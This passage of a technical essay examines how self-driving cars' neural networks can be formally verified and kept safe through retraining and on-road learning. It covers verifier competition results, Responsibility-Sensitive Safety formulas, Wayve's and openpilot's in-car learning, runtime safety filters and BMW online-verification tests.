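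The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved or refuted 3,164 of the 3,373 properties in the main track. These are its results on some benchmarks related to driving and on two kinds of general image classifier:

| Network | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Various | 34 | 16 | 0 |
| Small object detector, 52 × 52 pixel images | Still finds the object after small changes to the image | 66 | 0 | 6 |
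| Three traffic-sign classifiers, 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Same answer when every pixel may change by 1 to 15 brightness levels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Two small vision transformers, about 70,000 parameters each | Same answer when every pixel may change by 1 level | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16, 138 million parameters | Same answer after changes to between one pixel and all 150,528 input values | 18 | 0 | 0 |

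A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network has a full set of proofs, while the traffic-sign classifiers, about a hundredth of its size, have none. A good test score is also weak evidence of how a classifier handles images close to the test images. Two of the three classifiers classified more than 95% of German test signs correctly, but α,β-CROWN found misclassified images close to the test images in most of the cases it tried.

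The tools also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, the runner-up, gave none, although its developers had written it with an AI coding tool in two months. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, 77 more than the winner. It got full marks because nobody produced a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had already removed most of the properties they could find counterexamples for. ACT's proofs may be correct, but it gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere.

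Even the cruise-control results conflict. α,β-CROWN refuted 16 properties and two other tools refuted 17, so at least one property has both a "proof" and a "counterexample". Rounding probably explains the conflict, because the organisers accept counterexamples that miss by up to 0.0001. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, which safety engineers should want too.

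These networks are also much simpler than the software that drives a robotaxi. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, concludes that formal verification of end-to-end driving models is far less developed than benchmark testing.

### Nobody can write down "all images with a pedestrian"

The next obstacle is the specification problem, which faster computers would not solve. We'd like to prove that the network reports a pedestrian in every image that contains one, but nobody can define that set of images mathematically. It includes people in costumes, people half hidden by a van, and people seen through rain on the lens. A program that could decide exactly which images belong in the set would be a perfect pedestrian detector, and the car could use it instead of the network.

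Researchers usually verify a learned function over a "ball", meaning all images in which no pixel differs from a given photograph by more than some small amount. This suits small changes such as camera noise, but not large ones such as nightfall. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) points out that a ball big enough to contain the night-time version of a photograph also contains images that no camera could produce.

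They used a line instead of a ball. The team trained four small end-to-end steering networks, with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLUs, to keep to a lane at 20 mph in the CARLA simulator. At points along each route they rendered the view twice from the same camera position, once in clear weather and once in fog, for example. They then considered every blend of the two images:

$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{fog}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \quad 0 \le s \le 1$$

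The verifier now handles one unknown number instead of thousands of pixels. The team split the range of s into 16 pieces, computed bounds on the steering for each piece and kept the worst bounds.

They also had to decide how much steering error was too much. The car had 0.67 metres of room on each side of its lane. At speed v, a car with a distance L between its axles and a constant steering error Δδ drifts sideways by about

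$$\frac{v^2 T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta$$

in T seconds. With T set to 1.85 seconds, an error of about 0.84 degrees uses up all the room. A network passes if the disturbance cannot move its average steering along the route by more than that.

On a simulated highway, the calculated verdicts matched the driving results in all six cases with fog, night or low sun. This is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems because the team had chosen T using the highway laps, although the verdicts hold for a fairly wide range of T. On a second road with tighter bends, the verdicts matched in four of six cases. In the other two, a network trained in all conditions drove safely through fog and at night but failed the calculation. The verifier had allowed the strength of the disturbance to vary freely at each of 133 points, and some combinations pushed the steering past the limit. Real fog is patchy, but it is unlikely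 to vary in a way that pushes the steering in the same direction at every point.

Ghalan and colleagues also report failures "between the test cases". For a network trained only in clear weather, full-strength fog on the second road moved the average steering by 69% of the limit, but fog at 41% strength moved it by 101%. Checking only the two ends of a range can therefore miss the worst point. However, the car left its lane in full-strength fog, where the calculated error was within the limit, so the missed point does not explain the failure, although Ghalan and colleagues suggest it does. The car may have left its lane because, once it started to drift, it saw the road from positions that the calculation did not include.

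The proofs also fall short of what a passenger would want in other ways. Because the pass mark averages over the whole route, a pull to the left on one stretch can cancel a pull to the right on another. It also compares the steering with the same network's steering in clear weather, which may be poor. One network passed the calculation for low sun even though it used all 0.67 metres of room in its worst simulated lap.

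Even in a simulator, describing the disturbance was difficult. The team first tried a standard physical formula for fog. The result resembled the simulator's fog quite closely, but the network reacted much more strongly to the formula's version. They left out rain because CARLA renders it partly at random.

A second network can also generate the images. One benchmark in the competition uses a generator that takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, then produces a camera view of a vehicle at that distance. The verifier checks whether the network being tested estimates the distance correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties and refuted 12. Each proof covers every image the generator can produce from the chosen ranges, but not a real vehicle that looks unlike any of them.

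*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) measures how far a perception network's estimates are from the truth in different situations, instead of describing the images. From these errors it derives limits that hold with a chosen probability, then proves the rest of the system safe within those limits. The paper tests the method on a one-tenth-scale racing car with laser sensors. The result depends on the sample of errors, which has to come from conditions like those the car will meet.

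### Proofs that make assumptions about the road

When the inputs are distances and speeds instead of pixels, the set X is easy to write down. The environment is then the difficult part, because the proof depends on assumptions about brakes, road surfaces and other drivers.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) starts with a control envelope, a rule that limits what a controller may do without choosing the action. In the simplest example, a car at position p must stay at a positive position, and its controller sets the velocity v at least once every T seconds. The rule allows any v for which p + Tv is greater than zero. If the car is at 10 metres and T is 0.5 seconds, it may move towards zero at any speed below 20 m/s. The car is then still at a positive position when the controller next sets v, so by induction it stays safe however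 long the trip lasts.

They proved a more realistic version for two cars on a straight highway lane, using KeYmaera X, a program that checks each step of a proof. The proof covers any controller that stays within the envelope, learned or not. It does not show whether a particular network stays within the envelope, but a second tool can determine this by searching all the possible states for a violation.

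For adaptive cruise control, *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses the condition $2Bp \ge v^2$, where p is the gap, v the closing speed and B the braking rate. A car closing at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² therefore needs a gap of at least 10 metres.

The highway proof assumes that neither car reverses, that each has a known maximum speed and braking rate, and that the self-driving car can always brake at some minimum rate. Prebet and colleagues found that even a simulator can break such assumptions. The behaviour of highway-env, the simulator used to train the two networks they checked, did not match the written specification, and a network can't reliably learn to respect physical limits that its training environment ignores. After trying to fix the mismatches, the researchers still found numerous counterexamples.

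### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known proved rule for self-driving cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at the driving-technology company Mobileye and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS turns the legal duty of care into formulas, based on common-sense rules such as not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is poor.

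RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash, given reasonable assumptions about what other road users will do. It can't guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop others from driving into it.

For a car following another in the same lane, the safe gap is

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

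or zero if the result is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a while it responds, and then brakes at $b_r$ or more. The front car brakes at $b_f$ or less. The first two terms are how far the rear car travels before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

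Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds and acceleration of up to 2 m/s². The rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or more and the front car at 8 m/s² or less:

$$d = 10 + 0.25 + \frac{21^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 - 25 \approx 40 \text{ m}$$

The result is cautious because it assumes the rear car speeds up at the worst moment and then brakes gently. If the rear car held its speed and then braked at 8 m/s², it would need only 10 metres.

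Whenever the gap becomes smaller than d, the rear car must respond as the formula assumes and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The car therefore goes from one safe situation to the next without a collision in between. This argument is again a proof by induction. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a formal version of the rules for driving along a lane and a KeYmaera X proof that they prevent collisions.

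### When the assumptions fail

Suppose perception reports a gap of 41 metres when the true gap is 35. The reported gap satisfies the rule, so the rear car carries on. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car does the least that the rule requires, the rear car needs 5.4 metres more than it has to stop, and it hits the now stationary front car at about 24 km/h. The proof is still correct, but it applies to the reported gap, not the true one.

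A wrong assumption about braking has a similar effect. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, a rear car that started at the distance calculated as safe hits it at about 23 km/h. The table shows how the safe gap depends on each assumption.

| Change to the example | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Response takes 1 second | 56.5 m |
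| Rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |
| Front car stops instantly | 65.4 m |

A cautious company could always assume the values in the last row, but other drivers would keep moving into the gap, and traffic would get worse. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, which is sensible because the choice depends partly on how much risk society accepts, and mathematics cannot settle that. They also want different values for wet or icy roads, so the car would still have to recognise when a road was icy.

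For perception errors, they propose redundancy, with at least two independent subsystems able to detect any object. They calculate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate the sensing. This figure depends heavily on the subsystems being independent, and two detectors trained on the same fleet data may well miss the same unusual object.

### What survives retraining

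A proof about a network's weights applies only to those weights. Suppose retraining changes the output of the two-neuron network to $1.6h_1 + h_2$. When x is 1, the output is now 1.6, so the property is false for the retrained network, although the old proof is still correct for the original one.

One remedy is to prove the property for a range of weights in advance. In the toy network, the split proof works for any output weights between 0 and 1.5, provided the hidden neurons stay the same. A new release within that range needs no new proof. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) applies this idea to larger networks. A wider range allows more retraining but also loosens the bounds, eventually too much to prove the property. *NNV3* (2026) describes a newer tool that handles ranges of weights in two common types of layer. It is meant to cover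 rounding errors and hardware faults, which may be much smaller than the changes from a round of fleet learning.

Engineers can also reuse part of the earlier verification. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) describes a method that records which splits were useful in the old proof and tries them first on the new network. This made verification 2.4 times faster on average and up to 43 times faster. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) also reports faster checks in most cases, as long as the weights haven't changed much. If only the last layer has changed, the verifier can keep its bounds for all the earlier layers.

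The savings can be small even when the network stays the same and only the verification query changes. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reports speedups of up to 1.9 times from recording dead ends in the search. Das and colleagues achieved an average speedup of only 1.13 times over an earlier reuse method, and found that reuse is unlikely to help when different inputs make different neurons unstable.

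This reuse means a new proof takes less computation, but the new release still needs one, and the property may no longer be true of it. For small networks, computing time is hardly the problem. The steering calculations took a few minutes per case on one graphics processor, and the pairs of rendered images would still be usable after retraining. Full end-to-end driving models do not yet have a comparable proof to reuse.

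A proof about an outer rule lasts longer. The RSS formula contains no weights, so the safe gap in the example is 40 metres for every release. By contrast, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say mileage testing would have to start again after a change to a single line of planning code. After an update, a safety case can keep the proof of the rule, but engineers must reopen the claims that the car obeys the rule and measures the gap correctly.

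The claim that the car obeys the rule is easier to keep after retraining, because an unchanged runtime monitor can enforce the rule whatever the retrained planner proposes. But the monitor needs the gap to the vehicle ahead as an input, and if a retrained network estimates that gap, someone has to measure the network's errors again. The physical assumptions also need checking, even if the software hasn't changed. If worn brakes reduce the car's guaranteed braking from 4 to 3 m/s², the safe gap grows from 40 to 59 metres, and a car that still uses the old figure will follow too closely.

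## Experiments with learning on the road under runtime limits

If a fixed rule can constrain any planner, engineers could in principle let the planner learn while the car drives. They have tried this at low speed on a private road, and some cars on public roads already learn a few steering values. Other engineers have built limits meant to constrain any planner and tested them with a deliberately bad one.

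### A car that learned to follow a lane in 15 minutes

The car that NVIDIA described as learning on a private road belonged to Wayve. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) fitted a two-seat electric Renault Twizy with one forward-facing camera and motors for the steering and brakes. A small neural network, starting from random weights, used the camera image, speed and steering angle to set a new steering angle and a target speed.

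Since the car earned reward only for speed, and only until the safety driver took over, its score was in effect the distance it covered before a human had to rescue it. The team used a standard algorithm with two parts, an "actor" that chooses the action and a "critic" that estimates how much reward will follow. Training moves the critic's estimate Q for an action a in a situation s towards

$$Q(s_t, a_t) = r_{t+1} + 0.9\,Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

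where r is the reward just received. When the driver intervenes, the second term drops out, so an action that leads to an intervention gets a low value even if the car was moving well at the time. The actor then shifts towards actions with higher values. To make the car try new things, the software added random noise to its commands. The team had to tune this noise with care, because wilder noise covers more situations but is harder for a safety driver to anticipate.

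When the car left its lane and couldn't recover, the safety driver took control, which ended the episode and supplied the learning signal. The driver then took about 10 seconds to steer back to the middle of the lane, while the onboard computer took about 25 seconds to update the weights. If an episode ended for some other reason, such as another motorist wanting to use the road, the driver could undo the episode and restore the earlier weights.

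The test was a 250-metre stretch of road, at no more than 10 km/h:

| Policy | Training in the car | Metres per intervention | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random commands | None | 7.35 | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | None | 22.7 | 11 |
| Learned from raw images | 35 episodes, 37 minutes | 143.2 | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 episodes, 15 minutes | No interventions | 0 |

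The best policy trained over only 195.5 metres in total, less than the length of the road, so it can't have trained on every part of the route. It apparently learned something about lanes that carried over at least to the rest of that road.

This is very weak evidence of safety, though. If interventions came at random, a car that needed one every 83 metres on average would have about a 5% chance of finishing 250 metres without any. Kendall and colleagues also report the best performance for each model, and the 15 minutes exclude the time they spent tuning the algorithm in a simulator.

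The method also gives the car fewer chances to learn as its driving improves, because the car learns from the safety driver's interventions and needs fewer of them, as Kendall and colleagues acknowledge. A car that needed an intervention once every 10,000 km would have to drive that far for each one. On a public road, each intervention could be a near miss, at speeds that give the safety driver much less time to react than 10 km/h does.

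A year later, according to *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), Wayve extended its end-to-end approach to complex city streets with imitation learning, which trains a network to copy recorded human driving. The company had demonstrated learning in the car but found imitation learning a more practical way to reach city traffic, though I don't think this shows that learning in the car is impossible.

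### The steering values that openpilot learns

The driver assistance software openpilot, from the American company comma.ai, already adapts on the vehicle. Owners run it on a device they fit to their own cars. The company's *Supported Cars* page lists 332 models, and its 2025 release post *openpilot 0.10* mentions a fleet of 20,000 users. According to *openpilot 0.11*, the main driving model learns before release, in a neural-network simulator. In the car, the software learns only a few numbers that describe how that car steers.

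These numbers differ even between cars of the same model. *openpilot 0.9.0* lists tyre wear, tyre pressure and road quality among the reasons. One estimator compares the steering commands with the sideways acceleration that follows and fits a line to the results. If the line shows that the car responds weakly, the software steers harder. Another estimates the steering ratio (how far the steering wheel turns for each degree at the road wheels), tyre stiffness and any offset in the steering angle.

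comma.ai publishes its code, including *Source code for selfdrive.locationd.paramsd*, so anyone can look up the limits. These are from versions in the company's online documentation:

| Learned value | Limit | What the code does at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Steering ratio | Half to twice the standard figure for the car | Marks the estimates invalid |
| Tyre stiffness | One-fifth to five times standard | Marks the estimates invalid |
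| Steering offset | Changes by at most 20 degrees a second | Cuts the change to the limit |
| Sideways response to steering torque | Within 30% of standard | Cuts the value to the limit |
| Steering friction | Within 50% of standard | Cuts the value to the limit |

Some of these limits are loose. The limit of 20 degrees a second is far above the rate at which a wheel drifts out of alignment, although a separate check also marks the estimate invalid if the offset itself gets too large. The range for the steering ratio is also wide enough to matter. If a car's true ratio is 15, the controller should turn the steering wheel by 15 degrees to turn the road wheels by one degree. With a learned ratio of 29, which the code accepts, it would turn the steering wheel by 29 degrees, and the car would begin to turn almost twice as sharply as intended.

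The 30% limit is tighter. If the standard figure is correct but the learned one is 30% too low, the first command produces 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43 times the intended sideways acceleration. In both cases the software would detect the drift and correct it, so the error wouldn't persist unchanged. But these limits mainly catch absurd values. Comma.ai would need tests or proofs at the extremes to argue that every value within the limits is safe.

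The code also restricts when the car may learn. The torque estimator uses only data recorded above 54 km/h, in gentle curves, when the driver isn't overriding the steering. It needs at least 4,000 measurements, spread across weak and strong steering commands to the left and right. These limits keep out a lot of bad data, but the car also uses the values learned in gentle curves in sharper ones, where the tyres may respond differently.

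In 2025 comma.ai added a third estimator, for the delay between a steering command and the car's response. In *openpilot 0.9.9* it ran in "shadow mode", where the software calculates and records a value but doesn't use it to steer. This is a good way to introduce a learner, because bad estimates can't affect the steering. After checking the data, the company began using the learned value in *openpilot 0.10*. It reports that the values settled reliably for different cars. This shows that the estimator is stable, but not that its estimates are correct or that the cars steer better.

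The estimators also depend on one another. Both the driving model and the torque estimator rely on an accurate delay, so an error in the delay can cause an error in the torque values. Testing each value alone at its two extremes would miss these interactions. Six learned values have 2⁶, or 64, combinations of extremes, which is few enough to test, but a neural network with a million adjustable weights has far too many.

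*Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* describes a further, outer limit with three principles: the driver must pay attention, must always be able to take back control at once, and must have time to react to any change in the car's path. Safety code on a separate device between openpilot and the car enforces the second principle. This arrangement relies on an attentive human as the fallback, so a robotaxi needs a different fallback.

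### A trusted controller around an untrusted planner

The usual design without a human, often called a simplex architecture, has three parts. An advanced planner, which may be a neural network, does the normal driving. A much simpler controller can do very little, perhaps only brake the car to a stop in its lane, but engineers can verify it thoroughly. A switching rule checks each of the planner's proposals and hands control to the simple controller while that controller can still help.

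The rule depends on a set S of safe situations, from which the simple controller can always avoid a collision. The car may carry out the planner's proposal only if it will still be in S afterwards. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over while the car is still in S. As long as S is correct, the car never leaves it, whatever the planner proposes.

Researchers in reinforcement learning often call such a mechanism a shield. A safety filter is a gentler version that alters the proposal as little as possible:

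$$\text{choose the } v \text{ closest to } u \text{ for which the next situation is in } S$$

Here, u is the planner's proposed action and v is the action the car takes. If the planner proposes 50 km/h and any speed up to 42 km/h is safe, the filter sets the speed to 42 km/h instead of braking hard.

The simple controller can do more than brake. The truck developer Torc says its trucks can pull off the road at a safe location if a sensor fails. This is better than stopping in a motorway lane, but it needs working steering, some perception and a suitable place to stop, so there is more to verify.

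### Checking every plan before the car follows it

S is difficult to calculate in live traffic, where other people may do many different things. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) calculated it by working out everywhere each vehicle could be over the next few seconds. If the car's own region never overlaps another vehicle's, no collision is possible under the uncertainties and behaviours in the model. They tried the method in an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University.

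Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) then turned the idea into a layer that fits into existing planning software, which Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, describe. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, tested a version on a BMW 7 Series. It works like this:

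1. Any planner proposes a path.
2. The verifier calculates every legal movement that nearby road users could physically make.
3. It finds the last point on the proposed path from which the car can still escape a collision.
4. From that point it plans an emergency manoeuvre, by braking if that is enough and by swerving into another lane or onto the shoulder if not. The manoeuvre has to end somewhere the car can stay safe indefinitely.
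5. If this succeeds, the car may follow the proposed path as far as that point. If it fails, the car keeps to its previous verified plan, which already includes an emergency manoeuvre.

With step 5, the car always has an escape ready, so it doesn't need to find one during an emergency. It can also return to normal driving as soon as the verifier approves a new path.

Suppose the BMW is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) towards a stationary car, and the planner proposes to carry on at the same speed. Pek and Althoff assume a braking delay of 0.3 seconds and maximum braking of 4 m/s², so the car needs

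$$10 \times 0.3 + \frac{10^2}{2 \times 4} = 3 + 12.5 = 15.5 \text{ m}$$

to stop. To keep the example simple, assume that the verifier checks every 0.25 seconds, in which time the car covers 2.5 metres, and that braking is the only escape.

| Gap now | Gap after another 0.25 seconds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 20.0 m | 17.5 m | Carry on, because 17.5 is more than 15.5 |
| 17.5 m | 15.0 m | Brake now, because 15.0 is less than 15.5 |

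The car brakes from 17.5 metres and stops 2 metres short. The calculation uses no information about how the planner works, so the decision would be the same if the planner were a new release or a network that changed its weights a second ago.

### The BMW tests

Pek and Althoff made 127 test drives without a collision. In one experiment they replaced the planner with a deliberately bad one that aimed for random speeds and weaved. The BMW accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam car without reacting to it. The verifier let this continue for seven seconds, then stopped the BMW directly in front of the foam car. This is the most relevant test for a system that learns, since a bad update might produce equally senseless driving.

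In another experiment, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, the BMW swerved around a foam pedestrian. The calculations took 13 to 26 milliseconds in these three scenarios. The dummies and simulated road users kept the tests safe for people, but the traffic was much simpler than city traffic.

To see how often the verifier would interfere in ordinary traffic, Pek and Althoff applied it to recordings of a person driving a 17 km route in and near Munich. They report the worst of four drives, which is to their credit. Out of 6,157 checks, the verifier approved 6,056 and rejected 101, or 1.64%. They then examined the rejections by hand. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

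| Reason for the rejection | Number | Pek and Althoff's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Justified |
| Verifier lacked the right-of-way rules | 33 | Unjustified |
| Calculation failed to find an escape | 14 | Unjustified |
| Vehicle ahead left the mapped area | 7 | Unjustified |

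Of the 101 rejections, 54 were false alarms. The 18 in the second row are also debatable, since the road may have been clear even though the sensor data was uncertain. A cautious system should still react to such uncertainty, but a passenger would probably think the car had braked for no reason.

The false alarms were short. The longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%. At the route's average speed of 12.3 m/s, a following driver who didn't react would have come about 3 metres closer, assuming steady braking. That is tolerable at a normal following distance but dangerous if the driver is tailgating. Nearly two-thirds of the false alarms came from missing priority rules, which engineers could add. But this was a replay, so the verifier never braked the car and no other driver had to react.

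In a companion study, the same group used a simulation it built from Munich test drives. TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles* quotes Althoff as saying that the module prevented accidents without making the car drive worse. The announcement gives no intervention rates, so the BMW recordings are better evidence of how much the module restricts driving.

### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

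The verifier needs accurate obstacle positions, but a perception network may get these wrong in conditions it wasn't trained for. An out-of-distribution detector, such as the monitor in the simulated braking system SMIRK, is meant to detect those conditions. Some detectors measure how far an input is from the training data, and others check for signs that the network's confidence is low.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to distinguish three problems. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the network may not learn it from a few training images. A third sign may be well represented in the data, but the network still fails to learn it because of how engineers set up the training.

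This distinction matters because different monitors catch different problems. A map can show that the car has left Europe, but it can't identify a rare European sign. A detector that compares images with the training data may flag the rare sign, but it will probably accept the third, since the image looks familiar and the fault is in the network. Similarity to the training data is therefore poor evidence that the network will interpret an image correctly.

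The causes can also be mundane. Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras, sensor mountings that loosen and vibrate, heavier rain than the designers expected, and a software module that reports temperature in the wrong units. Several of these can begin long after release, and in only some cars.

Researchers often set a detector's threshold so that it catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs, then report how many familiar ones it wrongly flags. Even a low rate can produce too many false alarms on the road. Suppose a camera produces 10 images a second, or 36,000 an hour, and one in 10,000 is unfamiliar. A detector that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise about 363 alarms an hour, of which only three or four would be real. These figures are invented, but the problem is general because familiar images are so much more common than unfamiliar ones.

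A car could wait for five alarms in a row before reacting. That would remove many false alarms but would take half a second, in which a car at 108 km/h travels 15 metres. It would also remove fewer false alarms if errors came in clusters, as SMIRK's did.

False alarms can also be concentrated on one type of pedestrian. SMIRK's monitor rejected every geometric shape, but most of the pedestrian images it wrongly rejected showed the construction worker. An average false-alarm rate would have hidden this. The shapes were also an easy test, since a cone on an empty simulated road looks very little like a person. A real detector has to handle harder cases, such as a person carrying a sheet of plywood.

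### Adapting perception while driving

Besides raising an alarm, the car could adjust its perception network to the new conditions, which is called test-time adaptation. No human labels the images on the road, so the network typically has to learn by treating its own predictions as correct.

A toy detector can show both the benefit and the danger of learning on the road. It reports an object wherever the image contrast is above a threshold. It then moves the threshold to halfway between the average contrast of what it classified as objects and the average contrast of what it classified as empty road. In clear weather, objects have a contrast of 0.8 and empty road has a contrast of 0.2, so the threshold is 0.5.

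Fog now thickens gradually, first cutting the contrast of objects to 0.56 and of empty road to 0.14. The detector still labels everything correctly, so its threshold moves to 0.35. Then the contrasts fall to 0.4 and 0.1. The adapted detector still finds the objects, while one with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would miss them all. If the fog had come suddenly, the adaptive detector would have missed them too and had no correct examples of objects to learn from.

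The errors can also reinforce themselves. Suppose the threshold is back at 0.5 and the detector receives images of three lorries with a contrast of 0.9, a cyclist at 0.52, a pedestrian at 0.45 and three patches of empty road at 0.2. It misses the pedestrian and counts that image as empty road.

| Round | Threshold | Missed | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Pedestrian | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.53 | Pedestrian and cyclist | 0.61 |
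| 3 | 0.61 | Pedestrian and cyclist | 0.61 |

One mistake causes another, and the detector then stabilizes without correcting either. Its predictions now agree perfectly with its threshold, so a monitor that checked only for instability would miss both mistakes.

Forgetting is a different failure, in which adapting to new conditions makes the detector worse in earlier ones. After the gradual fog, the threshold ends at 0.25. If the car then drives into sunshine, a shadow with a contrast of 0.3 counts as an object and the car may brake for it. Similarly, a large network that adapted to a new city could lose accuracy in the previous one, and people might not notice until the car went back.

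A version of this problem appears in openpilot. A comment in *Source code for selfdrive.locationd.paramsd* explains that the estimate of tyre stiffness can fall on wet roads and then be too low on the next drive. The software can't detect this, so it resets the stiffness at the start of every drive. Long straight roads cause a different problem. They provide little information about how the car steers, so the estimator could become so uncertain that its values would then change rapidly. To prevent this, the code feeds the current estimate back in as weak evidence for itself.

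Resetting also works for a neural network, and the safety driver's undo command in Wayve's experiment did much the same. Engineers can also mix in old examples, as they do in fleet learning, or run a frozen copy of the network alongside the adaptive one and compare them. Each remedy has a drawback. A reset discards useful adaptation as well as harmful, and comparison with a frozen copy can reveal that the two networks' outputs differ but not which is right.

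### Whether an outer limit makes the learning harmless

The BMW tests partly support online learning. The switch works the same way whatever the planner's weights are, so if the car stays safe with a planner that drives at random, it should also stay safe with one that is learning. But several things can still go wrong.

The most serious problem is that the planner and the verifier may depend on the same perception. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. If one network supplies both parts and misses a pedestrian, the verifier will approve a plan that doesn't account for the pedestrian. If that network is also learning, its changes affect the verifier as well as the planner. A separate sensor with separate software for the verifier would help, provided it doesn't tend to miss the same things.

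Even a small learned value can weaken the limit. In the worked example, the verifier used a fixed braking delay of 0.3 seconds. If it used a learned delay instead, much as openpilot does for steering, and the estimate drifted to 0.1 seconds, it would require only 13.5 metres for stopping. It would approve the plan at 17.5 metres from the stationary car and brake at 15 metres. The car actually needs 15.5 metres, so it would hit the stationary car at about 7 km/h. The verifier should therefore use fixed worst-case values, even when the planner uses more accurate learned ones.

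Braking can also be the wrong response. When Pek and Althoff's car plans to stay in its lane, the verifier ignores vehicles behind it because the law requires them to keep their distance. If the car brakes, a lorry following too closely may still hit it, even though the lorry driver would be to blame. A car could also be hit after stopping on a level crossing or just beyond a blind bend, unless its engineers have excluded such places from the safe set.

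The guarantee also holds only if other road users behave as the model assumes. In the BMW tests, the prediction assumed that pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s (about 7 km/h), but a running child is faster. Engineers can raise this limit, but the predicted area each pedestrian could reach would then cover more of the road, and the car would brake more often. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety has a comparable trade-off in its assumptions about other drivers.

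The calculation misses other hazards because it only checks for overlaps between the car and known objects. It can't detect when the car blocks an ambulance, ignores a police officer's signal or frightens a cyclist by passing just outside the forbidden region. The test with the deliberately bad planner also shows this gap. The car weaved along the road for seven seconds before the verifier stepped in, but this counts as a success because the car hit nothing.

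Finally, learning can change how often the car needs the limit. Suppose a company put Wayve's 2018 reward into a car with a safety filter, and the filter's corrections neither reduced the reward nor ended the episode. The planner would have no reason to slow down for an obstacle, because the filter would always do it. It could learn to drive fast and leave every late stop to the filter. The rate of accidents from dangerous proposals is roughly

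$$\text{dangerous proposals per km} \times \text{share that the filter misses}$$

If the planner makes one dangerous proposal every 10,000 km and the filter misses one in 1,000, an accident follows about every 10 million km. If learning raises the rate to one dangerous proposal every 100 km, the same filter allows an accident about every 100,000 km, which makes the car a hundred times more dangerous. The learning would be harmless only if the filter caught every dangerous proposal.

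Engineers can reduce this risk by penalising the planner for each intervention and by tracking the intervention rate as a safety performance indicator. A rising rate would give the company a reason to freeze the learning or restore the earlier weights before anyone gets hurt. But the rate won't rise if the planner learns to drive in a dangerous way that the filter can't detect.

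## Simulation and scenario tests of each new release

If the weights stay fixed between releases, a developer can test the new software before it drives anyone. Engineers usually start with the cheapest tests. They replay recorded drives, simulate traffic that reacts to the car, run a library of dangerous scenarios and repeat some of them on a track. They may then run the new software in cars without letting it control them, before releasing it to part of the fleet.

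Serious crashes are too rare for ordinary driving to replace these tests. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates that it would take more than 10 billion miles of driving to show statistically that an automated system prevents fatal crashes.

### Replaying recorded drives

In log replay, engineers feed a recording of an earlier drive into the new software and examine its output. This works well for perception, because whether the new network finds a cyclist in a recorded image doesn't depend on what the car does next.

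For testing driving decisions, replay becomes misleading as soon as the new release acts differently from the recorded car. Suppose the recorded car was travelling at 12 m/s with another car 18 metres behind it at the same speed, and the new release brakes at 4 m/s². It stops after 3 seconds and 18 metres. The recorded follower doesn't slow down, so it covers 36 metres in that time and hits the stationary car at 43 km/h. The replay shows a crash, although a real driver would probably have braked. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes this problem. When a recorded follower overlaps the simulated car, engineers have to model what its driver would have done.

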